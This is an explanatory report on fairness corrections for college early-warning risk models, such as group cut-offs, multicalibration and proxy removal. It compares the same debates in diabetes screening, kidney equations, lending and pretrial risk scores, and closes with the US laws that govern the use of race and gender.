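Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to stop other inputs from standing in for the attribute. The college fits the model with the attribute included, so that each proxy gets only the weight it earns by itself. When the college scores students, it gives all of them the population average of the attribute instead of their own value. In the postcode example, 45% of students are first-generation, so the two steps are:

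- fitted model: risk = 0.10 + 0.10·G + 0.10·P
- model in use: risk = 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.10·P = 0.145 + 0.10·P

| Student | Actual risk | Blind model | Average value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation, P = 1 | 30% | 27% | 24.5% |
| Not first-generation, P = 1 | 20% | 27% | 24.5% |
| First-generation, P = 0 | 20% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Not first-generation, P = 0 | 10% | 12% | 14.5% |

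The weight on postcode falls back to 0.10, from 0.15 in the blind model. The typical error is 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the blind model and 8.6 if the college deletes postcode as well. Pope and Sydnor likewise claim that their method removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning the contentious inputs. They illustrate it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers.

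Whether a college should use this method depends on why first-generation students have worse recorded outcomes. If their extra 10 points of risk are real, the method understates every first-generation student's risk by 5.5 points, which is worse on average than the blind model. If the 10 points come only from harsh marking, the method overstates everyone's risk by the same 4.5 points, which removes the unfair gap of 2.5 points that the blind model left between the groups.

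The method can backfire when an input means different things in different groups. In the car insurance example, the fitted model subtracts a point for drivers from the group that likes red cars, which cancels the error. Giving everyone the average value spreads that subtraction over all drivers, so the group pays in full for its taste in red cars. A blind model would have put less weight on colour and overcharged the group by less. *Proxy Discrimination* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) reports that Altenburger and Ho, who studied the method in restaurant inspections, warn that it may not suit disparities caused by bias. They may have cases like this in mind.

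Prince and Schwarcz also see practical problems. An organisation has to collect the sensitive data and measure how well it predicts, and may be tempted to use race if it learns that race is highly predictive. The calculation is also harder outside linear regression. A decision tree that splits on first-generation status has no branch for an intermediate value such as 45%. One solution is to score each student twice, once as first-generation and once as not, and take a weighted average of the two scores.

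### Training under a constraint and predicting blind

Developers can instead leave the attribute out of the predictors and use it to constrain the model during fitting, for example by requiring the model to select the same share of each group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that such a model has to infer group membership from other attributes. They simulated 2,000 job applicants and an employer who had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. A model constrained to hire men and women at similar rates scored applicants higher for having long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

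They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to imitate past bias. The remaining inputs predicted gender poorly, with an AUC of 59%. Even so, the constraint turned 43 acceptances in the test data into rejections, including those of five women whose files resembled men's.

An early warning model could use students' majors as a proxy for gender. Suppose men leave college more often than women, most engineering students are men, most nursing students are women, and the college requires equal flag rates for men and women. The model can meet the requirement by lowering the risk scores of everyone in engineering and raising those of everyone in nursing. Women in engineering then lose offers of help, and men in nursing gain them.

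*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that applicants may respond to the incentives. The constrained admissions model favours fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This would give a woman considering machine learning a reason to choose another field, which could entrench the imbalance.

If the inputs reveal the attribute almost completely, as the application documents in Isley and colleagues' study did, a flexible model can infer it and avoid these mistakes, but the model is then still using the attribute. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers would even benefit from adding inputs that predict gender but are unrelated to the outcome.

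### One score with different cut-offs

With group cut-offs, the college ranks the students in each group by the same score and chooses how far down each list to go. Lipton and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate for a given share selected from each group, provided that the score is the best available estimate. The order within each group stays the same, as with the equitable planner described earlier. In the admissions data, the unconstrained model accepted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constraint could raise this only to 77.6%. Group cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

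A college that can call only 60 students can use the method to equalise miss rates. Suppose last year's records show the following:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who left | 100 | 50 |
| **One cut-off:** flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged and left | 30 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 70% | 88% |
| **Two cut-offs:** flagged | 38 | 22 |
| Flagged and left | 24 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 76% | 76% |

Equalising the miss rates replaced 12 students on the list with 12 others, and six in each set left. Both lists therefore contain 36 students who left, and accuracy did not fall. But the six leavers who were removed, all from group A, lost their chance of a call.

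Rodolfa and colleagues found that real trade-offs were nearly as small. They tested group cut-offs in four settings: the Kansas programme, which could reach 500 people; housing inspections in San Jose; requests for classroom funding; and school dropout in El Salvador. In El Salvador, the education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out. The researchers grouped students by whether they were unusually old for their grade. The unadjusted models found a much higher share of the dropouts in one group than in the other, in some cases as much as 250% higher.

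Group cut-offs greatly reduced the gaps in all four settings, and the share of flags that were wrong hardly changed. That share rose by an average of 0.06 percentage points across the models for the Kansas programme. The El Salvador results are less certain because the researchers had few years of data for testing the models.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that little accuracy is lost because these programmes can help only a small share of the people who need it. Each group has plenty of high-risk people just below the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off slightly reaches more of them. But a college that can call half its students may have to go much further down one group's list, where fewer students would leave. A later section covers whether a college may lawfully set cut-offs by race.

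### Six corrections at an Ontario college

In September 2026, McConvey and colleagues reported much less encouraging results from the Ontario college described earlier. They used 168,550 records of students entering their first semester and held back 42,138 for testing. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one that included age, gender and first-generation status, and treated it as a model they could not inspect or refit. Students counted as successful if they completed their programme in the time allowed.

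They applied six published corrections, some of which they had to adapt:

- GetFair tunes a single cut-off for everyone.
- Decoupled classifiers recalibrate the scores separately for each group.
- The reject option relabels students close to the cut-off according to their group.
- Modification with bias scores reverses predictions that seem to depend on group.
- Bias mitigation uses a second model to estimate whose prediction would change if they belonged to another group, and replaces some of those predictions.
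- Group-balanced conformal prediction sets a cut-off for each group so that the same share of every group gets a flag, in this case half.

The first table compares domestic and international students, and the second compares women and men. Each cell gives the false alarm rate and then the miss rate.

| Correction | Domestic | International | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% / 43.8% | 1.9% / 56.3% | |
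| GetFair | 5.2% / 49.9% | 1.9% / 56.4% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 7.9% / 43.8% | 1.9% / 56.3% | 0 |
| Reject option | 11.7% / 38.4% | 1.7% / 58.2% | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | 7.9% / 43.8% | 2.2% / 55.1% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 7.9% / 43.8% | 1.0% / 77.3% | 706 |
| Group-balanced | 37.1% / 16.4% | 50.0% / 8.7% | 15,485 |

| Correction | Women | Men | Predictions changed |
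|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% / 56.1% | 6.9% / 40.6% | |
| GetFair | 2.3% / 60.9% | 5.1% / 45.0% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 3.4% / 56.1% | 6.9% / 40.6% | 0 |
| Reject option | 5.9% / 49.6% | 10.6% / 34.1% | 1,688 |
| Modification with bias scores | 0.2% / 83.7% | 0.5% / 73.4% | 4,842 |
| Bias mitigation | 3.4% / 56.1% | 6.9% / 40.6% | 0 |
| Group-balanced | 40.7% / 12.1% | 36.5% / 11.8% | 14,329 |

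The reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap between domestic and international students. Both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as the favourable result. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, in every case removing a flag from an international student. The benefit of this is doubtful in an early warning system. The model had already missed more than half of the international students who went on to struggle, and after the changes it missed more than three-quarters.

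McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with fewer predictions of success. The reject option now narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16 points to about 9, though it missed more of the domestic students who were struggling. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could act only on a minority group.

Modification with bias scores made false alarm rates for men and women almost equal by cutting the number of flagged students from about 7,400 to 2,600. The miss rate rose by 28 percentage points for women and 33 for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the chosen measure improves while students are no better served.

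The group-balanced cut-offs nearly equalised the flag rates, but their target was to flag half of each group. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students to see in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose that target, so the workload is a reason to avoid the target rather than group cut-offs in general. A college could use the same method to flag 18% of each group, which would keep the list about as long as it was before.

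Rodolfa and colleagues kept the length of the list fixed and equalised miss rates. None of the six Ontario corrections did both, so these results don't contradict theirs. The Ontario study covers one college and uses a replica of its model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other colleges. But a college that buys a fairness correction should find out which group it favours, which error it equalises and how it changes the number of flags.

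### Calibrating scores in many subgroups

A college may care more about whether a score of 0.30 corresponds to the same actual outcome rate in every group than about equal error rates. It can use multicalibration, which checks the scores in many overlapping subgroups, such as first-generation students, part-time students and part-time first-generation women, and corrects them where they are too high or too low.

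Suppose 200 students in a past class each had a predicted risk of leaving of 0.30, and 60 of them left. The prediction matches the overall rate, but 32 of the 80 first-generation students left (40%), compared with 28 of the other 120 (23%). The college raises the first-generation students' scores to 0.40 and lowers the others' to 0.23. It then checks part-time students, who include members of both groups, and corrects their scores if necessary. This correction may undo some of the first, so the college repeats the checks until every subgroup's average score is within a chosen margin of the share who left.

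If the scores for a subgroup of n students are off by an average of d, shifting them by d reduces the total squared error by n × d². For the 80 first-generation students, the reduction is 80 × 0.10² = 0.8. The total can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections can be larger than the margin, and the process has to end.

The corrected score depends on the student's group, so this design is close to an aware model. Unlike an aware model, it changes scores only where past records show an error, and a college can apply it to a vendor's scores. It would suit a problem like Wisconsin's, where the same score meant different things for white and non-white students. But it reproduces any bias in the recorded outcomes, and it can't make error rates equal across groups.

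The Ontario study illustrates the second limitation. McConvey and colleagues calibrated scores separately for domestic and international students before trying the six corrections. This raised the miss rate from 37% to 44% for domestic students and from 41% to 56% for international students, so the gap grew from about 4 points to more than 12.

### Collecting better data

All the designs so far work with the records a college already has. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, argues for collecting more data about the group with worse average outcomes. When a model has limited information, it pulls each prediction towards the average for similar people, and members of that group get pulled towards a lower average. In a simple version of Reich's model, a student whose true outcome is a can expect a prediction of:

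(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

Here γ is the share of the variation within a group that the data explain. Suppose two students will both earn a grade average of 3.4, but one belongs to a group that averages 3.2 and the other to a group that averages 2.8. If γ is 0.5 for both groups, the students' expected predictions are 3.3 and 3.1. If the college collects enough data on the lower-scoring group to raise its γ to 0.8, the second student's expected prediction rises to 3.28. This can happen even if neither model includes group membership, because the other inputs reflect the difference in averages.

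Reich tested the idea on a US household survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills every month in 2014. A blind model using income, assets and debt approved a smaller share of reliable payers who had not studied beyond high school than of those who had. Using separate cut-offs for the two groups closed the gap, but partly by rejecting more of the better-educated payers. Adding detailed data on the less-educated group helped its reliable payers more at almost every cut-off and left the other group's approvals about the same.

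The simulated lender also made more money, though Reich did not subtract the cost of the data. The extra data included food security, family structure and use of social programmes, which many students would not want to share with a college. The gain was smaller when the lender approved almost everyone.

In an early warning system, the same pull produces more false alarms in the group with more dropouts and more misses in the group with fewer. A college should therefore collect more information about the group whose errors worry it, whether that is first-generation students who are too often flagged by mistake or students from better-off families who too often drop out without being flagged. The transcripts and surveys that Bird and colleagues suggested for Virginia would be an obvious place to start.

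### Problems with the group labels

Every design here depends on knowing which group each student belongs to, and college records are often poor. The Ontario college knew first-generation status for only 47% of its students, so McConvey and colleagues could not check how their model treated first-generation students. Students who skip the question may also differ from those who answer it. If the college counts every blank as "not first-generation", it puts some first-generation students in the wrong group and makes any gap look smaller.

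Analysts sometimes estimate missing race from a person's surname and address. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) warns that error rates calculated from such estimates can be wrong however much data there is. In the postcode example, suppose the college doesn't know who is first-generation and estimates it from postcode, which the blind model already uses. The model's average prediction is exactly right within each postcode group, so the audit finds no error, even though the model understates first-generation students' risk.

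In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) go further and infer the groups from patterns in the other inputs, then remove those patterns before fitting the model. They report smaller disparities on standard test datasets, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the inferred groups need not match race or any other real category. The method can also choose, from several possible groupings, the one with the smallest gap in outcomes, and that gap is weak evidence of the size of the gaps between real groups.

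A system of group cut-offs also needs a rule for which cut-off applies to a student who belongs to several groups, such as one who is both Black and Asian. An audit can count her in both groups, and subgroup calibration can handle overlaps too. The six Ontario corrections dealt with one attribute at a time, so they could not address problems specific to, say, older international women.

Some groups are too small for a model's error rate to be measured reliably. The Ontario college combined non-binary students, students who preferred not to state their gender and students with missing data into one category of 154 people. Only 42 were in the test data, and 18 of those succeeded. The model flagged six of the 18, a false alarm rate of 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 57%.

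Estimating a miss rate takes even more students, because only those who leave count toward it. With 100 leavers and a miss rate of 40%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. If 15% of a group leaves, the college needs about 670 students in that group to get 100 leavers. Combining several years helps, as long as the students and the model have not changed much.

A college that picks a separate model for each group can also choose badly when a group is small. Rodolfa and colleagues chose the best-performing model for each racial group in the Kansas programme. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the data, and the model that looked best for them often did so partly by luck. It seemed to need fewer flags than it really did to find its share of people at risk, so the programme would have flagged too few Hispanic people. The approach performed as well as a single model only when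 the researchers raised the Hispanic share above 20%.

### A test a college can run

A college choosing between a blind and an aware model can start by scoring a past class with both, as described earlier, and looking at the students whom only one model flags. Each model should flag as many students as advisers can see. The college should also audit both models, especially for scores near the cut-off, and find out whether being flagged would have helped the students whom only one model flagged.

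Suppose advisers can see 500 students, and the comparison looks like this:

| | Students | First-generation | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 460 | 200 | 230 |
| Only on the blind model's list | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Only on the aware model's list | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The aware model's list includes 20 more first-generation students and four more students who left. Of the 40 students it added, 45% left, compared with 35% of the 40 it dropped. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so the college should repeat the comparison on several classes before concluding that the aware list is better.

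If some of these students had already received help, such as a call from an adviser, a few may have stayed because of it, and the model that flagged them will look less accurate than it was. The Ontario college had run support programmes for years, but McConvey and colleagues had no record of who took part. A college that plans to run this test should start recording whom its advisers contact.

It is hardest to tell whether the calls help students, because a call may not keep a student who is likely to leave. A fair test would be to call a randomly chosen half of the 80 students who appear on only one list. But detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who return would take about 1,500 students in each group, or nearly 40 years at 80 students a year. Several colleges could combine their results, or one college could measure something that changes sooner, such as whether students applied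 for financial aid or cleared an unpaid bill. It could also ask the students it called whether they had wanted the help.

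## What happened in medicine, lending and criminal justice

Hospitals, lenders and courts also score people by predicted risk, and have had the same argument about using race and gender. Some medical researchers have gone further than those who study student models by asking how much a more accurate prediction benefits people, and the benefit is often small.

Three things determine whether a result from another field applies to a student model: whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy, whether a high score leads to help or a penalty, and how much the attribute adds to the prediction once the other inputs are known.

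### Diabetes screening

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, and early treatment can limit the damage. A screening test takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) fitted two models to data on about 18,000 adults from a national health survey. One model used only age and body mass index, and the other also used race and ethnicity.

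The same score from the race-blind model corresponded to different risks of diabetes depending on a person's race. About 2% of Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with slightly under 1.5% of white adults with a predicted risk of 2%. Adding race to the model largely solved the problem, while adding waist size, family history, income and several other inputs did not.

To find out what the better predictions were worth, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70. For someone with risk r, the average value of a test is then:

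70 × r − 1

This is zero when r is 1/70, or about 1.4%. Suppose a test costs $100, including time off work. An Asian patient with a true risk of 2% loses $40 on average if the blind model advises against a test. A white patient with a true risk of 1.2% loses $16 on average by taking one. Someone with a true risk of 1.4% loses almost nothing whether or not they take the test.

| Group | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from including race |
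|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain was $1.50 per person. A more accurate score benefits a patient only if it changes a decision that matters. Most people were far enough from the cut-off that a better estimate did not change the advice. The rest were close to the cut-off, where a test is worth little more than it costs, so changing the advice made little difference.

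The recorded outcome is unusually reliable here because the survey gave people blood tests. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn in a later review, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, that a model fitted only to doctors' diagnoses could understate risk in groups with less access to care. Colleges have no measure of learning as reliable as a blood test, though they know fairly reliably who re-enrolled.

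### When there isn't enough help for everyone

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for three other diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They took established models that include race and created race-blind versions by averaging each patient's predictions over the racial groups. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of correctly treating or screening one person who has the disease, before subtracting costs.

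| Disease | Same decision from both models | Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from including race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.5 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.8 |

The study calculated these gains by assuming that the original models were accurate. It therefore estimates the benefit of a correct racial adjustment but does not test whether the adjustments were correct.

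The gains were larger when Coots and colleagues assumed a shortage of statins. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could have them, the aware model would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 that the blind model provides. Many patients just below that cut-off would benefit from treatment, so the choice of who gets statins matters much more. But the aware model would also give lower priority to some lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and white patients.

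An advising office with a fixed number of calls is in this second position. When it adds one student, it drops another, so the overall gain depends on the difference between their risks. In the earlier example of a college that can call 500 students, the aware model's list included four more students who left. If a call prevents 15% of departures, calling those four would retain 0.6 more students on average. The choice of model therefore has little effect on the college's retention rate, although it determines whether 80 students are on the list.

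### Cancer recurrence

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors monitor patients in case the cancer returns. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built models to predict who needs closer monitoring. They used the records of 4,230 patients at a large health system in Southern California. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of white patients and between 12.5% and 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups.

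The table compares a race-blind model with one that includes race and lets its effect vary by cancer stage. Both flag patients with a predicted recurrence risk of at least 5%. Net benefit weighs the recurrences a model catches against the unnecessary monitoring it causes, and is shown as a percentage of the best possible result. The Asian group includes Pacific Islanders.

| Group | Miss rate, blind / aware | False alarm rate, blind / aware | Net benefit, blind / aware |
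|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race from a predictive model can lead to worse care for minority patients. The model without race missed more recurrences in every minority group, and its predictions for Black patients were too high at low risk and too low at high risk. Including race largely corrected those predictions.

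But the aware model was no better overall. Both models had an AUC of 75%, and the aware model missed 7.3% of all recurrences, compared with 7.2% for the blind model. Based on each group's recurrence rate, the aware model missed recurrences in about ten more white patients and about ten fewer patients from the other groups. Net benefit fell for white and Black patients and rose for Hispanic and Asian patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have had a net benefit of 67.5, higher than either model. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

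Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. The AUC for Hispanic and Asian patients fell from 72% to 68%, probably because the groups were small. Small groups were also the problem with Sawyer's separate equations.

This study resembles an early warning system in that a high score brings help. However, the cut-off was set low, at 5%, because a missed recurrence is far worse than an unnecessary scan. It flagged about three-quarters of the patients, and few colleges could call that share of their students. The outcome is also less certain than a blood test result, since Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment. A recurrence might have gone unrecorded if the patient rarely saw a doctor.

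### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This is hard to measure directly, so they estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, a widely used American equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function.

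A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the multiplier could delay treatment. American patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20. For a Black patient, the multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, which was too high to qualify. If her unadjusted estimate was falling by 2 points a year, she would have qualified about 1.4 years later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

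Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared several equations with measured kidney function. These are the median errors:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

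Critics were right that the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were. Many hospitals at first deleted the multiplier, which caused a larger error in the other direction. Refitting the equation without race spread the error between the groups, much as the blind model did in the postcode example. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between groups.

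Lower estimates also lead to more diagnoses. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*, projected that removing the multiplier would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from about 15% to 18%. A diagnosis can bring earlier specialist care, but a lower estimate can also lead a doctor to reduce a dose or avoid a drug. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too. The same estimate can therefore help or disadvantage a patient depending on the decision, as a predicted grade can for a student at a college.

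Coots, Linn and colleagues object to using a less accurate estimate to increase Black patients' access to transplants, because it could also lead to unnecessary treatment. They think policymakers who want a more equal allocation should confront that choice directly. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same argument about admissions.

### Giving back lost waiting time

In 2022 the US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function for new listings. It then required hospitals to find Black patients already on the list who should have qualified earlier and apply to correct their waiting time, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

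Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in a March 2026 paper covering 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, according to HealthDay. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. ConsultantLive reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among other candidates, who were the comparison group.

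The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes may have contributed. The study doesn't show that the new equation is more accurate, but it does suggest that an error of a few points near a cut-off had delayed some patients by years, and that correcting it helped some of them get a kidney.

The correction reached only some of those affected. At one transplant centre, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients regained waiting time, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died.

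Hospitals could make these corrections only because they knew which patients were Black. Lapid reported for Reuters that the researchers worried that efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney disease database would make such gaps harder to monitor. A college that switches to a blind model has the same reason to keep its group labels, since it may later need to find the students the old model disadvantaged.

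### Measuring causes instead of race

Many doctors object to using race as an input because it is a social category that groups together people with very different ancestry and living conditions. It may predict disease only because it stands in for causes that doctors could measure, such as diet, pollution or poor access to care. Using race may also make patients trust their doctors less and encourage the belief that racial gaps in health are biological.

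Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, replies that an input can help predict a disease without causing it. Manski sees race as one more fact that helps a doctor estimate risk, but accepts that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant.

Some newer tools use this approach. The American Heart Association's latest equations for cardiovascular risk leave out race and can include a measure of deprivation in the patient's postcode area. According to Coots, Linn and colleagues, the developers report that the predictions are accurate enough for Black adults. The new equations would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and the change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. The old equations overstated risk for every group, so these changes can't be attributed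 to removing race alone.

There is less evidence about a calculator that estimates whether a woman who has had a caesarean can later give birth vaginally. The original version gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success, and critics feared that doctors would discourage them from trying. The race-free replacement is about as accurate overall, but its developers did not report accuracy for each group. A model can be accurate overall and still make the kind of error that Bird and colleagues found in Virginia.

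*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) found that equations with and without race predicted symptoms, new illness and death about equally well. Switching to the race-free equations would still change the classification of lung impairment for an estimated 12.5 million Americans. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year, but the new results could also disqualify some people from certain jobs.

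Measuring a cause directly doesn't always work either, because the measurement may be worse for some groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines colorectal cancer screening, using data in which family history was less informative for Black patients. If a Black patient had no recorded family history, the record might have been incomplete. The paper's model, which included race, could give family history a different weight for each group. A college could face the same problem if first-generation students leave more questions blank on a survey about money or family support.

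KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools. The change to the kidney equation suggests that replacing race with a better predictor matters more than removing it. For a student model, the equivalent of cystatin C might be the data on working hours and unpaid bills suggested earlier.

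### Predicting cost instead of illness

A blind model can also fail because it predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial model that chose patients for extra care without using race. The model predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

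The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

Adding race to a model that predicts cost would not have solved this, because Black patients had lower costs and the model would have lowered their scores further. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that predicting a measure that included health would direct more help to Black patients. A college would make the same mistake if it decided who needed tutoring by predicting who would use it, because students who work in the evenings may need tutoring but seldom attend.

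### Gender and loan decisions

In lending, a high predicted risk of default leads a lender to refuse a loan or charge more for it. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a large public dataset of consumer loans to simulate legal rules that allowed lenders to use gender as a predictor, allowed them to collect it but not use it as a predictor, or banned them from collecting it. Excluding gender from the predictors substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits.

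This happens because women repaid more reliably than men with similar records. A gender-blind model gives both the same score, which overstates the women's risk. The lender then turns down some women who would probably have repaid, and loses good customers.

In simple statistical models, the harm from leaving out gender is omitted-variable bias. Kelley and colleagues traced the harm in machine-learning models to how developers select inputs. Developers create many possible inputs and keep the ones that improve predictions, so leaving out gender changes which ones they keep. If the law lets a lender collect gender, developers can reduce the harm by using it to rebalance the training data or choose the model's settings, even though the finished model doesn't use it.

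Repayment is a fairly trustworthy outcome, although a lender sees it only for people whose loans it approved. The harm is less likely to fall on the same group in student advising. A model that omits gender also tends to underpredict women's college grades, but in an early warning system this would bring women extra calls, while men whose risk was understated would lose help. If the same model were used to award scholarships, women would lose out, as they did in lending.

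These comparisons also assume that people behave the same way under either model. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, describe a theoretical model of hiring in which behaviour can change with the employer's decisions. In their model, hiding applicants' groups can help both sides, hurt both, or help one and hurt the other. Students might also change their behaviour, for instance by avoiding a course in which the college predicts they will struggle.

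### Gender, race and the risk of arrest

More than 60% of Americans live in places where judges can use risk scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A high score can lead a judge to keep that person in jail.

Scores that ignore gender tend to overstate women's risk. In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) used 14,310 cases to test a tool for federal offenders that leaves out gender. The tool predicted new arrests well for both women and men, but it overestimated women's chance of arrest at any given score. The researchers warn that treating women like men could lead to overly harsh punishment of women.

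Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found a similar pattern in Broward County, Florida, with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among people who scored 7 out of 10, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a score that took gender into account, partly because including gender made the score more accurate.

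These studies make a good case for including gender if arrests are a fair record of crime. Arrests are often not a fair record for comparing racial groups. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, a model that includes race will rate Black defendants as riskier even when both groups reoffend equally often, much as the model in the earlier example reproduced instructors' harsh marking.

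Police decisions can also make the records worse over time. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes systems that predict where crime will happen and send more police there. The extra police find more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction. This can happen even when the starting data are random.

In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) recommend leaving an input out of a risk score based on biased records if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more recorded offending but less actual offending, or the reverse. Suppose people in a heavily policed neighbourhood reoffend slightly less than others with the same history, but police arrest more of them. Including the neighbourhood would raise their scores even though their actual risk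 is lower. The recommendation is hard to apply because arrest records alone cannot show how much people actually reoffend.

A college has more reason to trust re-enrolment records than arrest records, because re-enrolment depends less on staff judgment than arrests do on police decisions. A model that predicts suspensions is much more like one that predicts arrests, because teachers may report Black students for behaviour that they overlook in white students. Course grades are between re-enrolment and suspensions, and how far a college can trust them depends on how much of the marking is anonymous.

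## What the law permits schools and colleges to do

American law treats race, gender, income and first-generation status differently. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any programme that receives federal money. Title IX, passed in 1972, prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education programmes. Neither law mentions income or parents' education. Public schools and colleges must also obey the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, under which courts review decisions based on some attributes more strictly than others.

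| Attribute | Federal statute | What a public college must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Title VI | A compelling interest, and that it uses race no more than necessary |
| Gender | Title IX | An important aim, and a substantial link between gender and that aim |
| Family income | None | A rational link to a legitimate aim |
| First-generation status | None | A rational link to a legitimate aim |

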